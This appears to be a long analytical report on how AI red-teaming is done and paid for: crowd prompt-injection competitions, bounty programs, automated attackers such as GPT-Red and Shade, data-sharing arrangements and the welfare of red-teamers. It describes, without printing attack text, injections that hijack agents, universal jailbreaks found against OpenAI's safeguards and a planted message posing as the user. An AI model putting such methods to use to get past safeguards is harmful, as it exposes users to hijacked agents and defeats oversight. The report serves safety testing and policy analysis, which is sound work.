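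It may also be hard to tell from an agent's behavior whether a person is in control. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), planned for December 11–13, asks participants to work on distinguishing agents that people steer from agents acting on their own. Participants will simulate agents whose controller is known, which should let them measure how often a method is right.

AI help makes participants more like real criminals, who can use it too. But if nobody records when participants use it, the results can't show whether people find attacks that automated methods miss, because a model may have suggested an attack credited to a person. Winning a competition with AI help is also little evidence of what people or AI could do alone. Participants who ask the same few models for ideas may also produce similar attacks, which would reduce the advantage of having a large crowd.

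Gray Swan's *Machine in the Middle* competition compares people working with AI agents to people or agents working alone, on speed, success and new techniques in cybersecurity. Participants have to complete a survey beforehand to be eligible for prizes. The survey helps measure their prior skill, but it can't show who thought of a particular attack during the contest.

Organizers could separate attacks that a person devised and a model wrote from attacks that a model devised and a person only submitted. To do so, they would need the drafts and the participants' conversations with AI models, and they would have to offer the same prize whether or not AI had helped.

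## What each method costs

The spring 2025 competition paid $171,800 in prizes and produced about 62,000 successful attacks, or roughly $2.77 per success. The late-2025 competition paid $40,000 for 8,648 successes, or $4.63 each. In Anthropic's 2022 study, which paid crowdworkers by the task, a conversation cost $1.50 to $1.90 and workers rated about 35% of conversations as successful, so each success cost between $4.30 and $5.40. These figures include only what the attackers received.

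### What the prize money leaves out

Organizers also pay staff to write scenarios, run the platform and hear appeals, and every model reply costs money. The table shows how these costs might add up for a competition the size of the late-2025 one. The prize pool and the numbers of scenarios, attempts and submissions are real, but the hours and rates are invented.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
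| Prizes | Actual prize pool | $40,000 |
| Scenario design | 41 scenarios, 20 staff hours each at $100 | $82,000 |
| Platform and support | 360 staff hours at $100 | $36,000 |
| Model usage | 271,588 attempts at 5 cents | $13,600 |
| Judging and appeals | 67,634 submissions at 2 cents, plus 200 staff hours at $100 | $21,400 |
| **Total** | | **$193,000** |

On these assumptions, prizes account for about a fifth of the budget, and each success costs about $22.

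The total still leaves out the participants' time. A competition is cheap for the organizer partly because most of this work is unpaid. If each attempt took one minute (another invented figure), participants in the spring competition worked 30,000 hours for an average of $5.73 an hour, and many of them won nothing. Paying everyone $50 an hour would have cost $1.5 million, or about $24 per success.

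### Why the two prices don't show a trend

The cost per success was two thirds higher in the later competition, but the two competitions differed too much to show how the cost of breaking models changed during 2025. The later one allowed only indirect injections, used newer models and usually required the attacker to conceal the attack. Dziemian and colleagues also removed exact duplicates before counting. In the spring competition, $10,000 of the prize money rewarded people for finding over-refusals rather than for successful attacks.

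Organizers set the prize pool before the competition starts. If twice as many people had entered and done equally well, the cost per success would have halved even though the models were no easier to break.

The later competition cost more per success than the spring 2025 one, but less per broken pairing of model and scenario. In the spring, participants broke all 968 pairings, at $177 each. For the later competition, Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,679 attacks, averaging about seven per pairing, so participants must have broken roughly 380 pairings, at about $105 each. The cost per broken pairing was lower because there were fewer repeated successes, with about 23 successes per broken pairing compared with 64 in the spring.

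### What an automated attack costs

Automation usually has a large fixed cost and a small cost for each attack. The fixed cost includes training the attacker and paying engineers to build environments and check the rewards. Wallace and colleagues give no dollar figure for training GPT-Red. If the attacker is just an ordinary model with instructions, the fixed cost may be only a few days of programming.

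The cost of each attack depends mainly on the number of queries. In the evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues, the medians ranged from 13 to 110 queries, but they exclude the scenarios in which the search failed after 800 queries, which still cost money.

Against GPT-5 Mini with the Spotlighting defense, for example, the search broke 47% of scenarios, with a median of 73.5 queries. Treating that median as an average, the expected number of queries per broken scenario is about

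$$73.5+\frac{0.53}{0.47}\times 800\approx 976$$

If each query cost 2 cents, a made-up price that covers the models that write and score the attacks, each broken scenario would cost about $20. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defense, the search broke every scenario with a median of 13 queries, which would cost 26 cents.

Most searches had stopped improving by 200 queries. Stopping each one there would reduce the GPT-5 Mini figure to around 300 queries, or $6, if few successes came later. Nasr and colleagues saved some money by caching a fixed part of the attacker's prompt, but their aim was to find out whether the defenses could be broken, not to minimize cost, so a team with a tight budget could probably spend less.

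The price of querying a model of a given ability has fallen steeply in recent years, but newer targets can require many more queries. GPT-Red broke 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1 and fewer than 4% against GPT-5.6, so it needed at least 20 times as many tries per success. The price per try would have to fall by the same factor to keep the cost of a success constant.

### The break-even point

Let $F$ be the fixed cost of an automated attacker, $c_a$ its cost per finding and $c_h$ the cost per finding with human attackers. A finding here is a distinct weakness that someone has confirmed. For $n$ findings, automation costs $F+c_a n$ and people cost $c_h n$. The two are equal when

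$$n=\frac{F}{c_h-c_a}$$

Automation is cheaper beyond that number if $c_h$ is greater than $c_a$. Shared costs, such as writing the same scenarios, cancel out. If the crowd has a fixed cost of its own, the developer should subtract it from $F$.

All the figures in this table are invented.

| Case | $F$ | $c_h$ | $c_a$ | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attacker | $500,000 | $250 | $50 | 2,500 findings |
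| Queries become ten times cheaper | $500,000 | $250 | $5 | 2,041 findings |
| Training becomes ten times cheaper too | $50,000 | $250 | $5 | 204 findings |
| Prompted attacker without training | $20,000 | $250 | $100 | 133 findings |
| Human cost includes only prizes | $500,000 | $50 | $50 | Never |

Cheaper queries make little difference in the second case because queries were already a small part of the cost. Cheaper training matters much more. In the last case, a developer compares the full cost of automation with only the prize money for a crowd, which was about a fifth of the total in the invented budget above.

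Using the same attacker on several models spreads the fixed cost across them. If each new model yields 500 findings, the trained attacker in the first case breaks even after five models. But attackers need updating. If retraining for each of the four later models costs $100,000, the fixed cost rises to $900,000 and the break-even point rises to 4,500 findings, or 900 per model.

Automated red-teaming can lose its cost advantage if its attacks keep exposing the same weaknesses. If each successful attack costs $50 but only one in ten reveals a new weakness, $c_a$ is $500 and people remain cheaper.

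A developer should also consider how much training improves on a prompted model. In OpenAI's data-theft test, GPT-Red's training helped mainly with the hard tasks. Suppose a developer spends $500,000 training an attacker that makes 2,500 findings, 2,000 of which a prompted model could have made. The 500 extra findings cost $1,000 each, which may still be worthwhile if they are serious.

### Why cost per success is a poor target

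Testing weaker models is the easiest way to lower the cost per success. Dividing the late-2025 prize pool evenly among all attempts gives about 15 cents per attempt. At that rate, a success against Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.73 and one against Claude Opus 4.5 about $29. Leaving out Opus would have made the competition look more efficient, but the organizers would have learned nothing about the model that was hardest to break.

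Repeated attacks also lower the average cost per attack. At $4.63 each, the 63 versions of one participant's attack account for about $292 of the prize pool. Replaying the original on other models and scenarios would have cost only the model usage.

New kinds of failure become more expensive to find as a search goes on. In the earlier worked example, the first 1,000 successes revealed 60 types of failure, and the next 1,000 would reveal seven or eight more. The cost of each new type would rise from $77 to about $600, but tracking only the cost per success would hide this increase because it would stay at $4.63.

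Developers would do better to track the cost of finding each new serious weakness. Someone has to judge which weaknesses are serious and which attacks count as the same, so the figure takes longer to produce and is easier to dispute.

### Bounties for software flaws and model failures

Bounty programs pay for findings according to their severity. The company sets the price of each finding but doesn't know how many it will receive. A competition also brings in an unpredictable number of findings, but its prize budget is fixed.

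OpenAI has separate bounty programs for security flaws in its software and for failures in how its AI products behave. A security flaw might let an outsider read another customer's files. When the security program began in 2023, it paid up to $20,000 and excluded model safety problems. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes OpenAI's explanation that these "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed." OpenAI raised the security program's maximum to $100,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*.

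OpenAI raised its security rewards again in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The highest base reward stayed at $100,000, but bonuses can now bring the total to $172,000. Some bonuses are for well-documented reports, because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate and fix the flaw.

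In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second program for safety problems, including prompt injections that hijack a user's agent (OpenAI, 2026). To qualify, an injection must work at least 50% of the time, while a competition may count one that works only once. The program excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes runs private bounty campaigns for particular harms, such as biological risks. Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT, reports that the maximum reward at launch was $7,500.

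| Program | What it pays for | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Late-2025 competition | A successful indirect injection | $4.63 on average |
| Spring 2025 competition | First break of one model in every new scenario of a wave | $300 |
| DEF CON 2024 | A systematic failure in OLMo | $500 |
| OpenAI safety bounty, March 2026 | A reproducible injection or other safety problem | Up to $7,500 |
| OpenAI security bounty, November 2026 | A critical flaw in a core product | Up to $30,000 |
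| OpenAI security bounty, November 2026 | An exceptional critical flaw | Up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |

The first figure is an average and the bounties are maximums, so the table exaggerates the differences between typical payments. Still, when the safety program opened, OpenAI's top reward for a security flaw was 13 times its top reward for a safety problem. Engineers can often fix a software flaw completely, but an injection may have thousands of variants, and blocking one may leave the others working. A report of a single injection is therefore probably worth less to the company, even if model failures do just as much harm.

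Higher rewards also attract more reports that someone has to read. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, split its bounty program into a public one and a private one. Suppose a reviewer needs 15 minutes per report and costs $60 an hour. If one report in five is valid, the company spends $75 on reviewing for each valid report. If AI-generated reports reduce that to one in twenty, it spends $300. A program that pays $7,500 rewards can afford this, but a competition that pays about $5 per success has to rely mostly on automatic judges.

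OpenAI also uses its own models to look for software flaws. The day before Pogorelec's report, it announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use its models to test its defenses. It raised bounties at the same time, so it seems to expect outsiders to find flaws that its own searches miss.

### Testing each new version

The spring 2025 competition lasted four weeks and the later one three, not counting the time needed to write the scenarios. Running the later competition every quarter would cost $160,000 a year in prizes alone. OpenAI had GPT-Red or an early version of it ready for every production model from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, a span of about six months. A quarterly competition would have run about twice in that time. Competitions can include unreleased models, as the spring one did, but a developer can't hold one after every change in training.

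Replaying old attacks is the cheapest way to test a new version. Running all 2,679 attacks in the late-2025 benchmark once would cost about $134 at the 5 cents per attempt assumed earlier. Replaying attacks can show whether old weaknesses have returned, but it reveals little about new ones.

Developers can compare model versions more easily with an automated attacker than with a crowd whose members change, because they can keep the attacker's weights, instructions and query limit the same. Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red against OpenAI's models from GPT-5.3 onward and found each version harder to break than the one before. The models had trained on such attacks, so part of the improvement may not extend to other attackers.

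### Who can afford each method

Only a few companies can train an attacker on GPT-Red's scale. A smaller developer can train a small model, as Padmakumar and colleagues did, or pay to prompt an existing one. An automated search needs no prize pool or publicity, so a small team can run one whenever it has a new version to test.

A well-funded university group can afford a modest competition. Nasr and colleagues offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges, or $500 per challenge, and participants broke all of them. An unknown developer might have to offer more to attract participants. Sponsors can also share the costs, as several companies and the UK institute did in late 2025. Dziemian and colleagues have published the software for their scenarios, so other teams can test models without building their own.

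The cheapest method is for researchers to attack their own system by hand. Nasr and colleagues recommend this to academics who propose a new defense, since they are often best placed to find its weaknesses. A small budget limits how thoroughly developers can test, but attackers may have far more to spend. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary AI chips can break it in 24 hours.

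## Who receives the data and who benefits

A successful attack is still useful after the organizer has paid the prize. A developer can train a model to resist it, a researcher can study why it worked, a security company can build it into a product, and a criminal can use it. After the late-2025 competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave different groups different parts of the data.

| Recipient | What it received |
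|---|---|
| Each partner developer | Attacks on its own models and on the open-weight models, which anyone can download |
| British and American government institutes | All the data |
| The public | The test environment, plus 95 successful attacks on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL |
| Anyone who asks | A test of their model on the full benchmark of 2,679 attacks |

Gray Swan, as the organizer, also has everything.

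The 95 public attacks are about 1% of the successes, and Dziemian and colleagues chose ones that had failed against every closed model. This choice protects users of closed models but gives outside researchers little to study about what breaks the strongest ones. It protects Qwen users less, because Alibaba can't update copies that people have already downloaded. The added risk is probably small, because 53% of the benchmark's attacks worked on Qwen in the reruns, so a criminal would hardly need the published ones.

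Developers also don't receive the attacks that broke their competitors' models. Anthropic received the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, for example, but its competitors did not. Those attacks worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, so OpenAI or Amazon could have learned a lot from them. Developers might refuse to take part if their rivals received a list of their weaknesses, so the competition may not be possible without this restriction. But the restriction means that only Gray Swan and the two institutes can compare attacks across all the closed models.

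### Publishing everything, or nothing

The HackAPrompt contest took a much more open approach in 2023. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports that the contest collected 600,000 prompts from 2,800 people in more than 50 countries, and includes a datasheet documenting the collection. The organizer, Prompt Labs, had told participants in advance in its *Challenge Rules* (2023) that it intended to open-source every submission after "anonymizing" it. This meant only that the company would withhold email addresses and other personal details that people supplied separately, so if someone typed their own name into a prompt, the name would become public.

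Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) says the attacks from the company's email contest will help both Microsoft and others evaluate existing defenses and build better ones.

At the opposite extreme, OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that criminals can't use it. The company has published the training method and described some of the attacks. It also disclosed the weaknesses that GPT-Red found in the office vending machine built by another company, Andon Labs. But OpenAI alone decides who sees the rest, and outsiders can't run GPT-Red to check the published success rates.

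OpenAI tested GPT-Red, its closed automated attacker, on a copy of the late-2025 competition. The people who had competed for prizes therefore also helped the company evaluate a system that can do some of the same work.

### What participants agree to

Gray Swan's entry terms allowed uses like this. Under the terms as of June 2025, entrants gave Gray Swan and its partners an irrevocable, worldwide license to use and share their attacks "for any purpose". The terms didn't transfer copyright, but entrants had to confirm that they owned any copyright in their attacks. The license covered every entry, whether or not it won anything.

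Under Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024), which cover its services generally, users own what they type and what the models reply, and the company may use both to develop and improve its services. Entrants in the 2025 DEF CON side contest agreed to these terms as well as the contest's own rules.

Neither document rules out training a commercial attacker or defense on people's attacks. But the spring 2025 competition page gave participants a narrower account of how their work would be used: "Gray Swan doesn't train our defenses on your attacks." According to the page, participants were directly helping developers secure their models and helping the UK institute with its research.

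Gray Swan sells two products relevant to this assurance. Shade is an automated attacker that companies can run against their own AI systems. Gray Swan's *Find AI Failures Before They Find You* advertises that techniques discovered in the Arena are "built into Shade's test scenarios". The other, Cygnal, blocks attacks on systems in use. On its homepage, Gray Swan describes Cygnal as "trained on the attacks that reliably work against the latest frontier models", without saying whose attacks they are.

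These statements don't prove that the company broke its promise. The promise was about defenses, and Shade is an attacker. Cygnal's training data might come from Gray Swan's staff, from Shade itself or from competitions that made no such promise. Still, a participant could reasonably have taken the 2025 page to mean that the attacks would go to developers and public researchers, not into a product for sale.

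The assurance is also hard to apply when one product's output is used to train another. Suppose Shade learns a technique from a participant in the crowd and generates its own version, which then goes into Cygnal's training data. The participant's idea has improved the defense, even though Cygnal was not trained on the participant's exact words. Organizers could avoid this ambiguity by stating separately whether they will use submissions to test models, train defenses, train attackers or build products.

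### A company with several kinds of customer

Developers sponsor Gray Swan's competitions, which rank those developers' models. Gray Swan's homepage lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and the UK institute among the organizations that trust it. The company also sells testing directly to developers and other businesses. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises that every evaluation uses information from the Arena, and its *The Red Team Your AI Hasn't Faced Yet* offers human red-teamers chosen from the Arena's top performers.

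These businesses give Gray Swan conflicting incentives. It has a reason to keep sponsors happy, which could lead it to test their models less harshly. It also has a reason to make AI systems look unsafe, because worried companies are more likely to buy Shade and Cygnal. Because it sells both an attack tool and a defense, it can also choose tests on which its own defense does well.

Several features of the competitions limit these risks. Participants see false model names, programs check most of the harmful actions, and the government institutes helped to judge appeals in spring 2025. Employees of rival developers and of both institutes co-wrote the late-2025 results, which would make it hard for one company to quietly improve its own ranking. Sponsorship didn't guarantee a good result. Amazon helped design the scenarios, but 51% of the benchmark's attacks worked on its Nova 1 Premier model.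 Anthropic proposed the competition and came first, but its models had also done best in the spring.

The commercial value of secrecy is harder to deal with. Gray Swan's homepage advertises that most of the crowd's attacks "haven't been published yet", and *Test Safety at Scale* makes the same point to developers. The company may be right that publishing the attacks would help criminals, but it would also lose a selling point, so someone without a product to sell should have a say in when to release them.

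### The dispute over LMArena

LMArena raises similar questions, though its crowd votes on models instead of attacking them. The platform, once called Chatbot Arena and now called Arena, has no connection with Gray Swan's Arena. Users type a question, see answers from two models side by side and vote for the answer they prefer. The votes produce a public ranking.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It accused LMArena of letting a few favored developers test many versions privately and publish only the best one. One developer tested 27 private versions before releasing a model that took second place.

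Choosing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality even if nobody cheats. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and luck in the voting shifts each score by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest of the 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. If LMArena keeps the earlier votes after release, the expected excess is

$$b\,\frac{m}{m+n}$$

where $b$ is the original excess, $m$ the number of votes before release and $n$ the number since. With $b=20$ and $m=1{,}000$, the excess falls to 10 points after another 1,000 votes and to 2 points after 9,000.

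Arena's *Our response* makes essentially this argument. It puts the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says fresh votes reduce it to zero. It also denies that the policy was secret or favored anyone. LMArena had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024, and it says any developer could submit as many versions as the platform had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, a smaller developer, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

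The reply is persuasive about long-run scores, but less so about the first weeks after a release, when a new model gets the most attention. LMArena accepted part of the criticism. It promised to state explicitly that every developer could test several versions, and to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once.

The other complaint was that some companies receive more data, an advantage that new votes don't remove. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that the two largest recipients got 20.4% and 19.2% of all LMArena's data, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. A developer can use the questions and votes to train its next model to please the same voters. LMArena disputes how much this helps, pointing out that a reported gain of 112% was measured on a separate set of 500 questions by an AI judge, not by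 its own voters. It says the shares are unequal because it shows the best models more often, since users prefer them, and because large companies often make several of these models. This is a sensible policy for a popular website, but it still gives more data to the companies that are already ahead.

*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LMArena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June. Under Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), users own their content but give the company a perpetual license to "derive revenue" from it, and model providers may use it to improve their products. The terms also forbid users to accept payment for votes, which protects the ranking from bribery but prevents voters from sharing in the revenue through payment per vote.

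Red-teaming platforms could produce the same inequality in data. In late 2025, the partner developers received far more attacks than a small developer could download. The partners can train on those attacks before the next round. New scenarios only partly reduce this advantage, because many attack strategies work in more than one scenario.

### Whether to publish the attacks

Publication lets people outside the large companies check the results and ask questions that the organizers didn't. For example, estimating how many types of failure a competition missed requires knowing how many types turned up once or twice. Nobody can make that estimate for the late-2025 competition from 95 attacks that were chosen because they failed on closed models. Published attacks also help smaller developers, who can't afford their own competition, train and test their models.

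The argument for restriction is strongest for attacks that work in many settings. One participant's template worked in 21 scenarios, and a criminal who obtained it would need little skill to adapt it. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe such templates only in general terms. A report of one failure in one unusual setting is much less useful to a criminal.

Restricting access to the attacks also keeps a test useful for longer. If a developer trains on published attacks, a later high score may show only that the model has learned those attacks. But partner developers already have part of the benchmark, the attacks on their own models, so an organizer that wants a fair test of later models would have to withhold some attacks from them too.

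Attacks are also hard to keep secret when they come from a crowd. The spring 2025 rules required participants to keep successful attacks private only until 30 days after the competition, after which they could presumably publish their own. The organizers could control whether the complete, sorted collection was released, but not whether individual attacks were. The full collection would be more convenient for both researchers and criminals.

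### Delay, graded access and public custody

A delayed release gives developers time to respond before everyone sees the attacks. LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024) describes a game in which thousands of players tried to make models say forbidden words. LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, planned to release the data publicly after a short delay so that it could disclose the data to developers first.

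A short delay before publication suits a game about rude words better than it suits attacks on agents. Developers can't always fix a type of injection in a month, and some will never update an old model. But attacks on closed models can become outdated quickly. None of the 2025 attacks that OpenAI replayed worked on GPT-5.6, so publishing them would probably do that model's users little harm.

Organizers could release attacks once they stop working instead of on a fixed date. Dziemian and colleagues had already checked which attacks on Qwen worked on closed models. The organizers could repeat that check every six months and release the attacks that no longer worked on any widely used model, so the public collection would grow over time. People who still ran older open-weight models would remain at risk, so the organizers would have to decide how many such users would justify withholding an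 attack.

Graded access gives more data to people who can show a need for it. The late-2025 arrangement was already graded, since developers, institutes and the public received different amounts. Testing on request is a useful middle level, because a small developer can learn its model's score without Gray Swan revealing the attacks. But the developer doesn't learn why the model failed or get material for training it, and has to rely on a company that sells testing and defenses. That reliance would be even more awkward for a university researcher studying the company's methods.

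Having public institutes hold the data could reduce this dependence. The British and American institutes have the full late-2025 data, don't sell a defense and can see weaknesses shared by several companies. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that CAISI worked with Gray Swan, the UK institute and several developers on the published analysis of the data.

The institutes aren't fully independent of the competitions, since the UK institute has also sponsored them. The institutes could give outsiders more confidence by inviting researchers to apply for access, publishing the rules for decisions and explaining refusals. Researchers could run their analyses on the institutes' computers and take away only the results. They could then count types of failure or test a claim about diversity without copying thousands of working attacks. This arrangement would be less useful to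 a developer that wanted to train on the attacks.

Graded access and public custody would be easier to apply to crowd data than to GPT-Red. OpenAI could give an institute a sample of GPT-Red's attacks, but the model can write new ones, so access to the model itself is much more sensitive. An institute could instead send OpenAI a set of scenarios and observe the runs.

### Prizes that most people don't win

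A competition moves financial risk from the organizer to the participants. The spring 2025 competition had 240 paid leaderboard places, 86 first-break bounties, 50 newcomers' prizes and 20 over-refusal prizes, which could have gone to at most 396 people. The shared pools could have brought at most another 450 people to the $100 minimum for payment. Leaving aside winnings from earlier competitions, no more than 846 of the almost 2,000 people who took part could have been paid, and the real number was probably far lower because the best participants could win several prizes.

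Gray Swan's license also covered attacks by participants who won nothing, and the company says on its website that more than three million attempts by red-teamers "drive our methods". These participants may therefore have contributed to a commercial product, though they knew the rules and losing is normal in a contest.

Under HackAPrompt's rules, if the law prevented Prompt Labs from sending a prize to the winner's country, the money would go to the next eligible competitor, but the company could still publish the winner's prompts. Gray Swan avoids part of this problem by excluding people from certain countries, but its terms make winners responsible for checking that they can legally accept a prize.

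Whether this is unfair depends partly on why people take part. *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers* describes a 23-year-old security engineer at the game company Blizzard who entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year. The engineer started for fun and sometimes enjoyed seeing AI fail. Someone with a full-time job may accept an unsuccessful weekend as part of a hobby, but a person who needs the income can't, and would usually be better off with hourly work.

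Hourly pay covers the time spent on failed attacks, so it is fairer to people who do necessary work but find nothing. It doesn't guarantee a good wage, because when a developer buys hours from a staffing firm, the price it pays isn't the worker's wage. The worker may also have no right to know how valuable a discovery was. An organizer could pay for a fixed number of hours and add bonuses for unusual findings. This would cost more, but the testing would no longer depend on unpaid work.

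### Disturbing work

The risk of distress varies greatly between kinds of red-teaming. Making an agent hide an email about a deadline is unlikely to upset anyone. Testing how a model responds to requests about child abuse or suicide may require people to write disturbing text and read the replies for hours. Contractors, such as Reflection's hourly workers, may have less freedom than competition entrants to avoid such material.

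Zhang and colleagues list possible harms, including secondary trauma (distress from exposure to other people's suffering) and fatigue from writing attacks repeatedly. They also warn that organizers may disproportionately burden members of marginalized groups by expecting them to provoke insults against people like themselves. Their evidence comes mainly from research on content moderators, who review harmful posts on social media. Red-teamers do somewhat similar work, but they also have to invent harmful requests. This could make the work more distressing, or less so for people who treat it as a puzzle.

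Zhang and colleagues use the comparison to question automation as a remedy. Social media companies automated moderation partly to save money and partly to reduce workers' exposure to harmful content. In their account, companies then expected the remaining moderators to work faster without giving them more support. High turnover and lawsuits followed. Automated systems also flagged harmless posts, including some about LGBTQ+ issues, and people then had to check those posts.

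Similarly, automating red-team attacks doesn't necessarily reduce what people have to read. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team writes attacks by hand and reads 1,000 replies. An automated attacker then elicits 100,000 replies, and people check only the 2% that an automated judge scores as most uncertain or severe. They now read 2,000 replies, twice as many as before, and a larger share may be disturbing.

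Zhang and colleagues want automation to improve red-teamers' skills and leave them in control of important decisions. They suggest training red-teamers on mild material first and gradually increasing its severity. A model could spare experts repetitive work by writing variations on their attacks. Software could turn realistic violent images into drawings, so that people could identify the harm without seeing every detail. Qian and colleagues organized a 2026 workshop with the same aim of expanding red-teaming while protecting people's expertise and well-being.

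These proposals are reasonable, but Zhang and colleagues don't test them on red-teamers. A drawing might hide a detail that matters, and someone who works only on difficult cases might find the job more tiring. Organizers could compare workers with and without these tools, measuring their distress and the failures they find.

The case for replacing people altogether is strongest where the material is very disturbing and a program can judge the results reliably. An automated attacker can try thousands of requests for known illegal material without a person writing any of them. Even if this slightly reduced the variety of attacks, sparing people the work could be worth it. The case is weaker for subtle harms, because people would still have to read many replies to correct the program's judgments.

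### Workers or research subjects

Ethics rules may not cover red-teamers even when the work could harm them. *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, by Kaushik, Lipton and London, examines the Common Rule, the US rules for research on people. The Common Rule applies to institutions that receive federal funds or have agreed to follow it, so it doesn't automatically bind a private company running a contest. Where it applies, an ethics board must review research that analyzes information about living people, or confirm that the research is exempt.

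The difficult question is whether an attack is information about the person who wrote it. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a crowdworker who does a task that a researcher could have done is usually part of the research team. A researcher who writes attacks for a study doesn't become its subject, so a crowdworker who does the same shouldn't either, unless the researchers analyze how the workers themselves behave.

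Under this distinction, if one team collects the attacks and another studies the workers who wrote them, neither may need the review that a single team doing both would need. Kaushik and colleagues describe a study in which crowdworkers provoked unsafe replies from a chatbot. The researchers also classified the offensive language, so someone could later study which workers tended to use which kinds. In another case, researchers used anonymized data to train models that predicted which crowdworker had written a text. Removing email addresses, as HackAPrompt promised to do, wouldn't prevent this kind of identification.

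Of 703 papers on language technology that used crowdworkers between 2015 and 2020, only 14 reported an ethical review or an exemption from one. Some of the others may not have needed a review, but with so few reporting one, organizers probably shouldn't assume that someone else is protecting their participants. They could warn people about the topics in advance, let them decline a scenario without losing other work, and provide support afterwards, whether or not the law treats them as research subjects.

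### Credit and careers

If crowdworkers are part of the research team, they also have a claim to credit. LMArena's terms allow the company to identify contributors by an anonymous ID, which protects their privacy but doesn't help them prove what they did. Removing names from a public collection of attacks has the same disadvantage. Organizers could let each person choose between staying anonymous and being credited by name, and could name whoever discovered a widely reusable attack without publishing its text.

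Participants' work is hardest to credit in Gray Swan's private arenas, where the nondisclosure agreements that Kahn describes may prevent them from telling another employer about their best work. A certificate stating their skill level and number of confirmed findings would give them evidence of their work without revealing a developer's weaknesses.

Many competitors benefit in other ways. Gray Swan has hired some of them, and it reported in June 2025 that it had paid red-teamers more than $370,000 over the previous year. It also claims to have connected "dozens of participants" with contracts and jobs. Its participant profiles record people's results, which can help those without a computer science degree show what they can do.

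The jobs substantially benefited the dozens of people who got them, but the Arena's community had about 15,000 members. Even if 100 had found work, that would be less than 1%. Many members never competed seriously, so this percentage understates a committed participant's chances. Platforms could help newcomers judge their prospects by publishing how many active participants earned money, how much the median one earned, and how many found paid work within a year.

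## Using crowds and automated attackers together

Large developers now use both people and programs to attack their models, and they use the results of each to guide the other. Developers can base thousands of automated attacks on a weakness that one person notices, or run an automated search to find the easy failures before people begin. They can also use human results to check whether an automated attacker's score predicts anything outside its own test.

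### People find an attack and programs vary it

Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, learns partly from people. Reflection reports that Shade's training includes techniques from the Arena, and Anthropic describes Shade as combining search, reinforcement learning and human insights. Reflection hired Gray Swan to run Shade against its Beam model, with up to 200 attempts at each scenario.

Reflection had also tested Beam with a single fixed injection, in which a planted message poses as the user. The injection worked in 3.1% of 949 trials on one benchmark and 3.6% of 560 on another. When Reflection added a short instruction to ignore commands in retrieved material, the rates fell to 0.3% and 0%. Shade, which could change its approach after each failure, eventually broke most of the scenarios on injections, cyberattacks, influence operations and other harmful content, although few of its attempts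 in them worked. It broke fewer than half of the biology and chemistry scenarios.

The two sets of tests used different scenarios, so Shade's persistence may not explain the whole difference. Shade's injection attacker had also trained against Claude models, and a version trained against Beam might have broken more.

Reflection's own staff worked in a similar way on a smaller scale. They made more than 2,000 attempts over 96 hours, following a list of 19 families of attack, and used automated attackers to add variety in some categories of harm. The safety team then read the automated conversations that seemed to break the rules to check that they did.

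GPT-Red, which also follows guidance from its operator, could play the same part at OpenAI by writing hundreds of versions of one tester's idea.

### Programs search first and people take what is left

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, of computing on a single A100, a common AI chip.

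OpenAI tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards' blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and never after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

Four private firms also spent more than a month looking for universal jailbreaks, using both expert testers and automated methods. OpenAI let them read its safety monitor's reasoning and see how its classifiers labeled each message, which real attackers can't do. Before launch, OpenAI fixed everything they found. The UK AI Security Institute had similar access and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block those jailbreaks, but the institute expects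 further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI doesn't say whether its automated search had finished before the outsiders began. Still, a very large search evidently left weaknesses that a skilled team with inside information could find quickly. The fall from 10% to 0% applies to one attack, and the institute's jailbreaks were presumably different.

Developers also use the testers' findings in automated testing. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing to make sure they no longer worked, then ran new searches with newer automated attackers.

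Running automated attacks first saves people from spending time on failures a program could have found. It also lowers the human attackers' success rate, because the developer has already fixed the easy failures. A developer that compares this rate with one from an earlier model, where people attacked first, will overestimate how much the new model improved.

### Checking an automated score against people

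An automated score depends on a judge and an attacker, and people can check both. To check its AI judge, Reflection had three people label each of 600 replies as a refusal, an answer or something else. The judge's label matched the majority's 91.5% of the time.

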